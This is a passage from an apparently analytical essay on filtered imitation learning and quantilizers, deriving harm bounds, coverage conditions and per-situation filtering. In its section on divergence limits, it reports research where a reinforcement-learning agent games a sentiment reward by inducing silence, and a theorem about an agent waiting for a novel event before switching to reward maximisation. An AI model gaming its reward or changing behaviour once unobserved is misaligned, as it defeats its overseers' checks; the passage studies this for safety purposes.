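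Their synthetic experiment uses such a task. The situation is a random number s between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator picks an action uniformly between s/2 and (s + 1)/2. The reward is higher the closer the action is to 1 − s, but is −1 for any action outside the demonstrator's range. Copying the demonstrator perfectly would earn 0.61 on average, and always taking the best action within the range would earn 0.83. In two thirds of situations that best action is at the very edge of the range, so a policy that aims for it imprecisely can easily land outside and receive −1.

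Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained small networks on datasets of several sizes, using several quantiles and 50 random seeds for each combination. Stricter quantiles had less bias, but their returns varied more from seed to seed, and the best quantile depended on the size of the dataset. This matches the worked example. However, the value network learned from the same data, so a small dataset made both the scorer and the imitator worse, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

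They also tested QFIL on D4RL, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. It beat plain cloning on all twelve locomotion datasets, and on ten of them it beat cloning only the highest-scoring episodes. They tried four quantiles and reported the best, so these results are evidence that filtering by action value works, but they don't show how performance changes with p.

The dependence on dataset size also appears in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025), a theoretical analysis of a linear classifier trained on a filtered set of labelled examples. In the paper's simulations, keeping every example gave the lowest error when data was scarce or the labels were poor, and heavy pruning did so only when data was abundant and the labels were good. The filter kept the hardest examples rather than the best ones, so this result supports the general pattern more than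 any particular value of p.

### Capped scores, noisy scorers and heavy tails

Studies commonly find that an intermediate fraction works best, but it is often far larger than 0.6% or 4%. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports a synthetic test with 10,000 training pairs, 30% of them clean. The error was 0.00165 with all the data, 0.00087 with the best half, 0.00118 with the best 10% and 0.00288 with the best 1%. It varied little for fractions between 20% and 50%. The worked example's best fraction for the same N is 0.6%, which in this test would have given a much larger error than not filtering.

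One reason for the difference is that quality there cannot improve further once the corrupted pairs are gone, however strict the filter. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* (Hegedűs, Galoro Leite and colleagues, 2025) explains the same problem for breeders. If 10% of pigs have damaged tails and the breeder records only whether there is damage, the other 90% look equally good, so selecting fewer than 90% achieves nothing more.

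Customer ratings often work this way. Suppose that 40% of support conversations get five stars and the rest get one. The average score can then rise by at most 1.22 standard deviations, which it does at p = 40%. A normal distribution would give a rise of 2.15 at p = 4%. If the developer keeps only 4%, chosen at random from the five-star conversations, the imitator loses nine tenths of its useful examples without raising the average score further. The selection guarantee still limits harm to 2.5 times the base rate, because a random choice among tied conversations favours none of them. Robot data can be close to this case too. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022), most episodes already scored well, and cloning the full set did as well as or better than cloning the top part.

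Noise in the scorer also favours a larger p. When scores and true quality are jointly normal, breeders calculate the true gain by multiplying the selection intensity by the correlation between the two, as in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*. If that correlation is 0.5, every gain in the table halves while the penalty stays the same. The best p then rises from 4% to about 11% for 1,000 demonstrations, and from 0.6% to about 2% for 10,000. A developer who evaluates the finished imitator with the same scorer won't notice this, and will choose a filter that is too strict for true performance and has a weaker guarantee.

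Two experiments on language models are consistent with imperfect scorers, though neither isolates the cause. *Filter, Then Reweight* (2026) discarded the reasoning attempts that a teacher model considered least probable. Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 60.8% when it discarded 20% of the attempts, and between 58.1% and 58.8% when it discarded 10%, 30% or 40%. The two-point gap may partly be chance. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) found that tightening its filter at first improved a code-writing model by removing wrong examples, then made it worse by leaving too little data.

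Fat-tailed scores instead favor keeping a smaller fraction. If scores follow an exponential distribution, the top fraction p averages log(1/p) standard deviations above the mean, so the gain equals the divergence budget: 2.3 at 10%, 4.6 at 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%. The average kept score is always one standard deviation above the cut-off. With the penalty from the worked example, the best number of demonstrations to keep is about six, whether the developer has a thousand or a million.

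Copying six demonstrations might be reasonable if they really are that much better, but extreme scores can also come from extreme scorer errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence protects against a scorer's errors when they have light tails, but not when they have heavy ones. Keeping only the top fraction p sets a stronger limit, because no demonstration can become more than 1/p times as likely as before. The average size of the errors can therefore grow at most 1/p-fold, which is still a lot when p is small. Suppose a recording fault gives one conversation in 500 an impossibly high rating. These conversations make up 2% of the kept set at p = 10%, 20% at p = 1%, and a third at p = 0.6%, the fraction that looked best for 10,000 demonstrations.

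## Whether estimation error can outweigh the selection guarantee

The selection guarantee limits expected harm under Q_p to μ/p. But the developer deploys an imitator that learned from n = pN examples, and wherever it differs from Q_p, it may do harm that the guarantee doesn't cover. For harms that are rare among the demonstrators, this extra harm can be far larger than μ/p. Whether this can happen depends on the size of the full dataset, the complexity of the task and the base harm rate, but for practical purposes not on p.

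### What a small sample does not break

Take a task with only one situation, such as answering the same refund request every time. Suppose the system picks one of the kept demonstrations at random and replays it. Its expected harm is the total harm in the kept set divided by n. Harm is never negative, so the kept set can't contain more of it than the full set does, and the full set contains Nμ on average. The expected harm of replaying is therefore at most

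Nμ/n = Nμ/(pN) = μ/p.

The bound holds for any N, even if only one demonstration is kept. The demonstrations don't have to be independent, so they could all come from the same five support agents. The argument also doesn't depend on the true cut-off score, so noise in the estimated cut-off doesn't affect it. Even a scorer that searched the dataset for the most harmful demonstrations couldn't raise the average harm of the kept set above μ/p.

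The actual risk, however, depends heavily on which episodes the developer happens to collect. Suppose that one human episode in a million does serious harm, and a developer collects 10,000 episodes and keeps 100. About 99% of such datasets contain no harmful episode, so replaying them is safe. About 1% contain one, and if the scorer ranks it in the top 100, the system repeats it one time in a hundred. The average risk across datasets is then 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, which equals μ/p.

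The simplest imitator in the K-reply case does this, because it gives each reply as often as it occurs in the kept set. With ten demonstrations and a hundred equally likely replies, its distance from Q_p is at least 0.9, yet its expected harm can't exceed μ/p. So the full guarantee can hold despite a large estimation error, as long as the imitator only does things that people did in the same situation.

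A similar result holds when there are many situations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* analyses an imitator that copies the observed frequency of each action in each situation. Its expected shortfall comes only from episodes that reach a situation missing from the data. But in most real tasks nearly every situation is new, so the imitator has to generalise and the replay argument no longer applies.

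### Two bounds for an imitator that generalises

Suppose that the kept episodes are independent draws from Q_p and that the policy class contains Q_p. Then the general bound applies, and H² is at most 2L/(pN) with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose also that the harm from any episode is at most R.

A simple bound follows from total variation distance, which is never larger than H. Moving a share x of the probability from harmless behaviour to the worst behaviour adds Rx to the expected harm, so

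expected harm ≤ μ/p + R√(2L/(pN)).

This bound is loose because total variation gives differences in common and rare behaviour the same weight.

A sharper bound uses the square roots that define H. The square root of the expected harm is the length of a vector with one entry, √(probability × harm), for each behaviour. By the triangle inequality, the imitator's vector can't be longer than Q_p's vector plus the difference between the two, and the length of that difference is at most √R·H. This gives

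√(expected harm) ≤ √(μ/p) + √(2RL/(pN)).

Since (x + y)² is never more than 2x² + 2y², squaring both sides gives

expected harm ≤ 2μ/p + 4RL/(pN).

Both terms are proportional to 1/p. A filter ten times as strict makes each of them ten times as large, so p has no effect on which is larger. The estimation term is the larger one whenever

μ/R < 2L/N.

(The constants don't deserve much weight. A slightly looser bound with 3μ/p as its first term would put the crossing at 4L/(3N).)

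If the harm is all-or-nothing, μ/R is the share of human episodes that do harm, and Nμ/R is the expected number of harmful episodes in the full dataset. So estimation error dominates the bound when that expected number is less than 2L.

The table gives an example with N = 10,000, L = 10, R = 1 and a base harm rate of one in a million.

| Kept fraction p | Demonstrations left, n | Selection guarantee μ/p | Simple bound for the imitator | Sharper bound for the imitator |
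|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.0001% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.001% | 14% | 4% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 45% | 40% |

In the sharper bound, the estimation term is 2,000 times the selection term in every row, including the one with no filtering, so filtering didn't create the imbalance. The two terms would be equal with 20 million demonstrations. L = 10 is a generous assumption, because at δ = 5% it allows only about 1,100 candidate policies.

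In the simple bound, the selection term grows as 1/p and the estimation term only as 1/√p, so the selection term eventually matches the estimation term as p falls. But in this example that happens only when p is about five in ten billion, which is meaningless with 10,000 demonstrations.

For more common harms, the two terms are closer in size. The support company's base rate of false promises is 0.1%, and the terms would be equal at a base rate of 0.2%, so the estimation term is only twice the selection term. At p = 10%, the sharper bound is 2% + 4% = 6%, compared with a guarantee of 1% for Q_p itself.

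Both bounds are upper limits derived from standard lemmas, not measured. A bound of 40% means only that this theory can't rule out a real imitator doing harm in 40% of its episodes. The bounds can also fail with probability δ, in which case the only limit left is R.

### A situation missing from the kept set

The 1/(pN) scaling is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose the human agents never do harm, so μ is zero and the selection guarantee is perfect. Occasionally, a customer asks to close a dead relative's account. The human agents always check the customer's authority first, but a careless reply would disclose the relative's private details.

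If this situation occurs with frequency 1/n under Q_p, the chance that none of the n kept demonstrations includes it is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. In that case, the imitator's behaviour in the situation depends entirely on how it generalises from other situations. If the imitator always discloses the details, the expected harm per episode is R/n, which equals R/(pN) since n = pN.

A frequency of 1/n is the worst case. The kept set is more likely to miss rarer situations, but they also come up less often after deployment. It is unlikely to miss more common ones, with a 0.7% chance at a frequency of 5/n. Averaged over the datasets a developer might have collected, the harm from a single situation is at most about 0.37R/n. With N = 10,000 and a base harm rate of one in a million, this bound is 37 times μ/p for any p.

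Suppose there are S such situations, each with a frequency of 1/n and two possible actions, one of which is harmful. The expected harm can then be as high as 0.37SR/n. There are 2^S possible policies, so L is about 0.69S when S is large. With μ = 0, the square-root form of the sharper bound gives 2RL/n, or about 1.4SR/n, which is less than four times the expected harm that can occur.

A better learning algorithm wouldn't remove this problem in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* points out that a learner has no information about what the expert would do in situations missing from its data, so it has to act arbitrarily there. For every learner given n demonstrations, including one that may consult the expert during training, the paper constructs a task where the expected shortfall is of order (number of situations × T²)/n. This construction uses a separate rule for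 each of the T steps, but Foster and colleagues show that sharing one rule across steps doesn't remove the 1/n scaling. Even with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every learner loses reward of order T/n on some task when each step is worth up to one point. If we count lost reward as harm, R is T, so the harm is of order R/n.

These tasks are worst cases, and a real imitator often has some basis for generalising well. A model that has learned to check a customer's authority before changing an address may well do the same before closing an account. But this depends on the model and its earlier training, not on the selection guarantee.

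Filtering can also discard information the developer already had. A situation that occurs in 1% of conversations appears about a hundred times among 10,000. If the scores don't depend on whether the situation occurs and the developer keeps the top 1%, there is a 37% chance that no example of it remains.

### Why the cap on ratios does not carry over

The selection guarantee relies on no behaviour being more than 1/p times as likely under Q_p as under D. To inherit the guarantee, the imitator would need a similar limit on how much more likely it is than humans to produce each behaviour, but training doesn't provide one.

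Log loss penalises the imitator for giving a low probability to what the demonstrators did. It penalises inventions, meaning things no human does, only indirectly, because they take probability away from the demonstrated behaviour. Suppose an imitator puts 1% of its probability on inventions and otherwise matches Q_p. Its loss is only about 0.01 nats per demonstration higher than a perfect imitator's. After 100 demonstrations, the data are still 37% as likely under this imitator as under a perfect one, so training only weakly favours the perfect one. But the inventions are infinitely more likely under the imitator than under D, which gives them zero probability.

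Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study a ratio that training does control. They measure how often the data contain responses that are at least M times as likely under the data distribution as under the model. They prove that next-token training can make such responses rare faster than it reduces the usual measure of prediction error, and without the usual dependence on response length. This helps a developer who wants the model to be able to produce every good response in the data. But a guarantee about harm requires a limit on how far the model's probability for a response can rise above the human probability, and this result only limits how far it can fall below.

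In their simplest example, an event has a small probability f, and the training set has no more than 1/f examples. There is a substantial chance that the event never appears in the data, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the data from the model is then infinite, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. This error usually doesn't matter for safety, because the model has only dropped something rare. The opposite error, in which the model gives a small probability to something that never happens under D, barely changes the log loss but may be catastrophic.

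Carey proves that if a strategy gives any probability to an action that no demonstrator takes, its possible loss has no limit. Suppose that this action has a hidden loss of m and that every other action has none. The demonstrators incur no loss because they never take it. The strategy's expected loss is m times the probability it gives to the action, and m can be as large as we like.

Carey is criticising methods that mix imitation with optimisation, but the theorem applies to any strategy. Neural networks normally turn their outputs into probabilities with a function that is never zero, so practically every neural imitator that chooses among a fixed set of actions gives some probability to actions no human takes. The two combined bounds avoid Carey's conclusion only because they assume a largest possible harm R, which is easy to estimate for a refund but may not be for a system whose mistakes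 could spread beyond a single episode.

For part of their analysis, Liu and colleagues assume a cap on the ratios, requiring that no policy the student could learn makes any episode more than e^B times as likely as the teacher does. If this were true with Q_p as the teacher, the imitator's expected harm would be at most e^B·μ/p, with no separate estimation term. They consider this assumption more natural than the opposite one when the student is a smaller model that concentrates on part of what the teacher does. It is less natural for an imitator that has to guess in new situations. The cap can also grow with the length of the episode because the ratios at each step multiply, so an excess of 10% per step becomes a factor of 6.7 over 20 steps.

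### Divergence limits anchored to an imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model may stray from human behaviour even if it stays close to a base model that imitates human text. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning and penalise it for diverging from such a base model, hoping that this will also keep it close to human behaviour.

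In the paper's simplest case, trusted humans never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The divergence that training controls, between the humans and the imitator, is only 0.005 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the humans, because it sometimes takes an action they never take. An agent can therefore have a small divergence from an imitator that was trained to a small divergence from humans, and still have a large divergence from the humans themselves.

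Their main theorem is about an idealised imitator that weights every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. One such hypothesis is that the demonstrators behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then start maximising reward. Until the event happens, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the normal one, so no amount of earlier data counts against it, and it has less weight only because its program is longer.

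An agent that maximizes reward can therefore wait for a simple event that has not yet happened, then switch to a nearly optimal strategy. Its divergence from the imitator is limited by roughly the length of the extra program needed to describe the event and the reward. This is a problem when nearly optimal strategies exploit flaws in the reward. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

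No real system is such an imitator, so the paper also reports an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, played by Mixtral, and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The sentiment model gave an empty reply half the maximum score, and the agent learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing either. It used much of its divergence budget to start the silence, and continuing it added very little further divergence.

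A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to make a behaviour about 22,000 times as likely as the base model does. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations such a model learns from has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the base model but further than that from the humans. Their guess is plausible, but they did not measure how often human teachers do this. The evidence that the agents performed worse than the base model is clearer. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model's above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of cases and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget.

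A filtered imitator is in a better position as long as it only acts out what it has learned. Cohen and colleagues note that these simple, inhuman behaviours are fairly unlikely in samples drawn directly from the imitator. The agent found them because it was searching for reward. The same danger arises when a developer optimises the imitator further, or picks the highest-scoring of many candidates it generates, because the scorer may give the imitator's mistakes high scores.

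### Asking for help instead of guessing

An imitator that never made an action more likely than the demonstrators do would not have this problem. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the demonstrators gives it.

For example, suppose that under one plausible hypothesis agents give a refund 2% of the time and refuse it 98% of the time, and under another the figures are 10% and 90%. The imitator gives a refund 2% of the time and refuses it 90% of the time. In the remaining 8% of cases, it asks a demonstrator what to do.

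As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator can't overrate any action. If the demonstrations come from Q_p, then for every behaviour a,

imitator(a) ≤ Q_p(a) ≤ D(a)/p.

The harm from the imitator's own choices is then at most μ/p for any n. With few demonstrations, the imitator asks for help more often instead of causing more harm. It also asks less often over time, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite even over an infinite lifetime.

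The main drawback is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible hypotheses. They are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophic outcomes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses. The method also requires a demonstrator to be available after deployment. For filtered imitation, the demonstrator would have to perform at the level of the top fraction p, or the system would be learning from a different distribution.

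### When the statistical trade-off matters less

In a reply in the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the writer expects the purely statistical trade-off between safety and filtering to be fairly unimportant, and worries more about training distributions that aren't safe to begin with. The writer thinks the point of quantilizers is to be safer than systems that aren't generative models when the training distribution is safe and a mild filter is enough. The reply doesn't discuss sample size specifically, but we can compare its claim with the condition on μ.

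The reply is right if the demonstrators are unsafe. Suppose that 5% of human episodes do harm, which is 25 times the crossing at 0.2%, with N, L and R as before. At p = 10%, selection alone could produce harm in half of all episodes, and collecting more demonstrations would barely lower that ceiling. The developer would do better to look for safer demonstrators or a scorer that penalises the harm.

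If harm is as rare as one in a million, the condition gives the opposite result, because the worst-case estimation term is 2,000 times the selection term. But the developer can't learn from 10,000 demonstrations that harm is this rare. If they check every one and find no harm, they can be 95% confident only that μ is below about 3/N, or 0.03%. At p = 1%, this gives a selection ceiling of 3%, not the 0.01% in the table. The ceiling the developer can verify is then about 3/(pN), so it also rises when there are fewer demonstrations. It is therefore reasonable to worry about the training distribution even when the dataset looks clean.

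The reply could also be right for a different reason, which is that most of the imitator's errors may be harmless. The bound on H implies that behaviour that never occurs under Q_p makes up at most 2L/(pN) of the imitator's episodes. This is 2% at p = 10% and 20% at p = 1%. Suppose that a fraction κ of this invented behaviour does harm R and the rest does none. The harm from inventions then stays below μ/p if

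κ < μN/(2RL).

In the example, this means that fewer than one in 2,000 inventions may be harmful, again regardless of p. For the support company's false promises, κ could be as high as one half.

Some kinds of error easily meet this condition. An uncertain imitator may fall back on ordinary human behaviour, in which case its distribution is a mixture of Q_p and D. No such mixture makes any behaviour more than 1/p times as likely as D does, so this error lowers the score but the guarantee still holds. A language model that learned from a large amount of human writing before it saw the kept demonstrations may err in roughly this way, if that writing was reasonably safe. Many harms also require skill, so a support model that loses track of a conversation is much more likely to write something useless than to commit an elaborate fraud.

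For a car or a robot working near people, a much larger share of errors is dangerous, because a small mistake in steering or force can injure someone. Errors also come closer to the worst case when someone is looking for them. A customer who wants an undeserved refund can keep rephrasing the request until the system faces a situation that the kept demonstrations don't cover, and that situation is then no longer rare.

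## When the kept demonstrations miss the hard situations

A single cut-off score rarely keeps the same share of demonstrations in every situation. For example, customers who ask about opening hours tend to rate the agent highly, and customers who dispute a bill tend to give low ratings, however well the agent replies. A filter on ratings therefore discards most of the billing disputes.

Let p(x) be the share of demonstrations that the filter keeps in situation x, where x is whatever the system can observe before it acts. The overall kept fraction p is the average of p(x). Suppose half of the support company's 10,000 conversations begin with an easy request and half with a hard one, and the filter keeps 20% of the easy conversations and 0.2% of the hard ones.

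| Situation | Demonstrations collected | Kept share p(x) | Demonstrations kept | Share of the kept set | Most that harm can multiply, 1/p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 99% | 5 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 | 1% | 500 |

Half of the customers will still bring hard requests after deployment, and on those requests harm can rise 500-fold, although the overall p of 10.1% suggests a rise of only about tenfold.

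### The corrected bound

The selection guarantee is that no pair (x, a) of situation and action is more than 1/p times as likely under Q_p as under D. This is still true in the example, but partly because hard situations are rare under Q_p. A deployed system can't make them rare, because it meets each situation x with the ordinary frequency D(x) and chooses only the action.

Within situation x, the filter keeps a share p(x) of what people do and scales it up by 1/p(x), so

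Q_p(a given x) ≤ D(a given x)/p(x).

Let μ(x) be the expected harm when people act in situation x. Multiplying by the harm, adding up over actions and averaging over the situations that the system will meet gives

expected harm ≤ Σ D(x)·μ(x)/p(x).

If p(x) is the same everywhere, this is the old ceiling μ/p. If p(x) varies but μ(x) doesn't, the new ceiling is higher, because the average of 1/p(x) is then greater than 1 divided by the average of p(x). In the example, the average of 1/p(x) is 252.5. With a base rate of 0.1% in both kinds of conversation, the ceiling on false promises is 0.5% for easy requests and 50% for hard ones, or about 25% overall, compared with 1% under the old formula. Harm reaches the 25% ceiling if customers always give their highest ratings to false promises.

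How much the correction matters depends on whether people do harm in easy or hard conversations. If they do it only in easy ones, the ceiling is 5 times the base rate, which is better than under the old formula. If they do it only in hard ones, the ceiling is 500 times the base rate. I expect most jobs to be closer to the second case, since people make more serious mistakes when the task is difficult.

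The average divergence from human behaviour also rises, here from 2.3 nats to 3.9. It is the average of log(1/p(x)) over the situations that the system will meet. A filter that kept the same fraction p in every situation would have to be as strict as p = 2% to diverge that much.

Estimation error also gets worse. The general bound limits the squared Hellinger distance to 2L/1,010, but that is an average over the kept set, where hard situations have a weight of 1%. After deployment their weight is 50%, so errors there count about 50 times as much. The limit on the average squared distance becomes 2L/20, as if the developer had filtered evenly and kept 20 conversations out of 10,000. Where p(x) is zero, as with the request to close a dead relative's account, there is no limit.

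### How uneven real filters are

The clearest measurements come from mathematics, where developers often let a language model attempt each problem several times and train on the correct solutions. The kept share p(x) is then the model's success rate on problem x. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a widely used dataset of this kind had no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest problems. The hardest difficulty level had the most problems in the original collection, but it supplied only 10.5% of the dataset's solutions.

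A model's success rate on a problem can also be close to 0% or 100%. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026), one model almost always solved about 40% of the problems in one set and almost always failed on about 18%.

Extra attempts can still leave most hard problems without a correct solution. In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a model made eight attempts at each of 32,737 problems that it had solved at most once in four earlier tries. Only 5.54% of the attempts succeeded, and only 23.75% of the problems got at least one correct solution. If every attempt had the same 5.54% chance of success, about 37% of the problems would have got one, so p(x) must vary a good deal even among the hard problems. Injecting random embeddings into the model's input raised the share of problems with a correct solution to 49.68%, but training on the larger collection improved the final model by only 1.66 percentage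 points.

These solutions came from models, and human demonstrations may be less uneven. The robot data in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* are less uneven. About 90% of the episodes scored above 0.75 on the three easier tasks, and about half scored above 0.8 on the hardest one. With a common cut-off in that range, p(x) would differ across tasks by a factor of roughly two rather than a hundred.

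An imitator tends to do worse on whatever is rare in its data, even when the data haven't been filtered. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) argues this and illustrates it with simulated robot arms. A single cut-off can create this imbalance in a dataset that didn't have it, such as the support company's, which started with 5,000 hard conversations.

### Coverage conditions

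Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, who study how to train agents from recordings, call requirements of this kind coverage conditions. *A Tutorial* (2025) distinguishes all-policy coverage, where the data must adequately cover the behaviour of every possible policy, from single-policy coverage, where the data must adequately cover the behaviour of only one. All-policy coverage is difficult to satisfy.

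Filtering by score also requires the data to contain high scores in every situation. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) quantify this requirement in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* They mainly study a method that trains one model on episodes of every quality and then requests a high return (total score). Their coverage condition is that, in every situation, the demonstrators get the requested return with probability at least α. They also analyse cloning the top fraction of episodes, which requires at least a share α of the episodes in each situation to score above the overall cut-off. Here α is the smallest p(x), which is 0.002 for the support company.

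Even with unlimited data, coverage matters if events are unpredictable. Suppose an episode has H steps worth up to one point each, and the outcome of a step departs from the predictable one with probability at most ε. The policy's average return is then below the requested return (or, for the top fraction, below the cut-off) by at most

ε·(1/α + 2)·H².

With α = 0.002 and 20 steps, this exceeds the 20 points available unless ε is below about one in 10,000, and customers are much less predictable than that.

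Randomness is a problem because an easy conversation can turn into a hard one. If a customer gets angry halfway through and the filter has kept only 0.2% of the conversations where this happened, the factor for the next reply is 500, no matter how the conversation began. When nothing random happens after the start, the factors for the separate steps cancel and leave a total of at most 1/p(x) for the opening situation. Otherwise they may not cancel, and the corrected bound holds only for single decisions.

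With limited data, the coverage probability divides the whole estimation error. For a finite class of policies that contains the target, the loss in return is at most of order

(C/α)·H²·(log(number of policies/δ)/N)^(1/4).

C is the largest ratio between how often the ideal policy reaches a situation and how often the data contain it. Halving α doubles the limit, and restoring it takes 16 times as much data because the limit shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fourth root is necessary. The later result by Foster and colleagues for plain cloning has a square root, and if that held here, the factor would be 4 instead of 16.

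For cloning the top fraction, this term uses pN instead of N and has no separate factor of 1/α. The comparison is now with the kept set, so C accounts for coverage. For opening situations, C is the largest value of p/p(x), about 50 in the example.

Several small counterexamples show that these conditions matter. In one, with illustrative numbers, a safe action always earns 0.99, while a gamble earns 1 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The demonstrators choose each half of the time. The top 0.5% of their episodes are then all winning gambles, so an imitator of those episodes always gambles and earns 0.01 on average. Keeping the top 50.5% instead solves this problem, because almost all of those episodes are safe choices.

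In another example, no cut-off works. The demonstrators take a good action 1% of the time and it succeeds 99% of the time, while their usual action succeeds 1% of the time. Half of all successes come from the usual action, so an imitator trained only on the successes takes the good action half the time. It succeeds in 50% of episodes, compared with 2% for the demonstrators and 99% for always taking the good action.

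Coverage can also fail when the task itself has no randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task with a better and a worse branch. In the better branch, the rewarded action earns one point per step, but demonstrators take it only 10% of the time. In the worse branch, it earns half a point, and they take it half the time. Moderately high scores therefore come mostly from the worse branch. The imitator would learn to choose the better branch only from an episode whose score is impossible in the worse one. For a task of H steps, finding such an episode takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recordings, or ten billion for 20 steps. A method that learns the value of individual steps needs only examples of each step.

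The same contrast appears when every recorded episode from one starting point fails, every episode from another succeeds, and both groups pass through the same place. Joining the first part of a failing episode to the last part of a successful one gives a route to success from the first starting point. A filter that keeps only successes discards every episode that begins there, so p(x) = 0 at that point.

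These are constructed cases, but the paper also tests neural networks on the problem, using 100 recorded random walks in a simulated plane. When the goal was surrounded by a ring where the walker lost points, hardly any walk could end with a positive total, and the return-conditioned models never learned to reach one. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

### Ranking within each situation

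A direct fix is to rank each demonstration only against others from the same situation and keep the top fraction p of each group. Then p(x) equals p in every situation, and the ceiling returns to μ/p. In the example, the developer would keep 505 easy conversations and 505 hard ones. If each kind has ten possible replies, the limit on the expected total variation distance falls from 0.47 to 0.07 for hard requests and rises from 0.05 to 0.07 for easy ones.

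Small groups don't weaken the guarantee for a system that simply replays what it kept, because the replay argument holds within each group.

Human support agents meet most situations only once, so it is hard to get ten demonstrations of the same situation. At p = 1% the developer needs a hundred, so 10,000 demonstrations cover at most a hundred situations. When the demonstrator is a language model, the developer only has to pay for more attempts. Tong and colleagues made their model keep trying each problem until it had a set number of correct solutions or reached a limit on attempts.

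*RAFT* (2023) trains language models on their own best-scoring answers, mostly by ranking answers to the same prompt. Its scorer learned by comparing answers to the same prompt, so its scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Ranking across prompts needs only one answer to each and is more sample-efficient, but it makes sense only if scores are comparable across prompts.

A developer without repeated demonstrations can estimate the expected score for each situation. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, point out that favouring high returns favours episodes with lucky starts. They fit a model that predicts the return from the starting situation, and judge each episode by how far its return exceeded the prediction. This corrects for differences in the average score but not in the spread. Suppose scores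 are normally distributed and vary half as much for hard requests as for easy ones. After subtracting the averages, a single cut-off that keeps 10% of all conversations keeps about 17% of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones.

QFIL sets a separate cut-off for each situation, which avoids this problem as long as the cut-offs are accurate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that a related method, BAIL, may discard all the data in some situations when its estimate is too high. QFIL also didn't always outperform a single cut-off for whole episodes. It scored 91.0 against 57.3 in the simplest simulated maze, but 61.7 against 65.3 in a more varied version. Because QFIL judges single actions rather than whole episodes, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking within situations.

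A cruder option is to group situations by difficulty and set a lower cut-off for the harder ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeNovoSWE*, trained a model on another model's attempts to write whole software repositories. They estimated each task's difficulty from the length of the code and the opinions of two language models, then kept attempts that passed at least 90% of tests on the easiest tasks and 60% on the hardest. The trained model scored 0.500 and 0.271 on two benchmarks, against 0.488 and 0.264 with the best fixed cut-off. A fixed cut-off of 95% did worst, at 0.481 and 0.250. The gains fit the theory but could be due to chance, since the benchmarks have only 50 and 104 tasks and a looser set of difficulty-based cut-offs did slightly worse than the best fixed one.

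Ranking within situations also keeps demonstrations that a single cut-off for all situations would reject. Of the 505 hard conversations in the example, 495 score below the old cut-off. A low score alone isn't a reason to drop them, because the system will get hard requests and these conversations show the best that people managed. But if everyone handled a situation badly, the best tenth may still be bad. When people do harm in 20% of such cases, the ceiling at p = 10% is above 100%.

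Some evidence from reinforcement learning supports leaving such cases out. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that training on problems where all of a model's answers were wrong could significantly harm the model. The method trained the model to avoid the wrong answers instead of copying them, so the finding applies only loosely to imitation.

A developer who ranks demonstrations within each situation could also set a minimum acceptable score, and have the system pass a request to a person when no demonstration for that situation reaches the minimum. The system then has to recognise such requests. The rejected demonstrations are useful for teaching it to do so, because they contain examples of the requests even if they don't show how to answer them.

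## Experiments on imitating the top-scoring demonstrations

Carey used human demonstrations to test filtered imitation as a quantilizer in three simple games. Each scorer measured something other than true performance, so a system could score highly while playing badly.

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach a finish line. True performance depends on how quickly it finishes, but the scorer measures how far to the right the car is at each step. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot is meant to stay upright and move forward, but the scorer measures how far it leans forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the scorer uses the game's own points. Carey assumed that the designer dislikes trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely, and subtracted a penalty for this from true performance.

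He cloned the top 50%, 25%, 10% and 1% of the demonstrations and plotted the results over five random seeds. (His description of the method gives a range of 12.5% to 50%, which doesn't match the plot or his discussion of the 1% results.)

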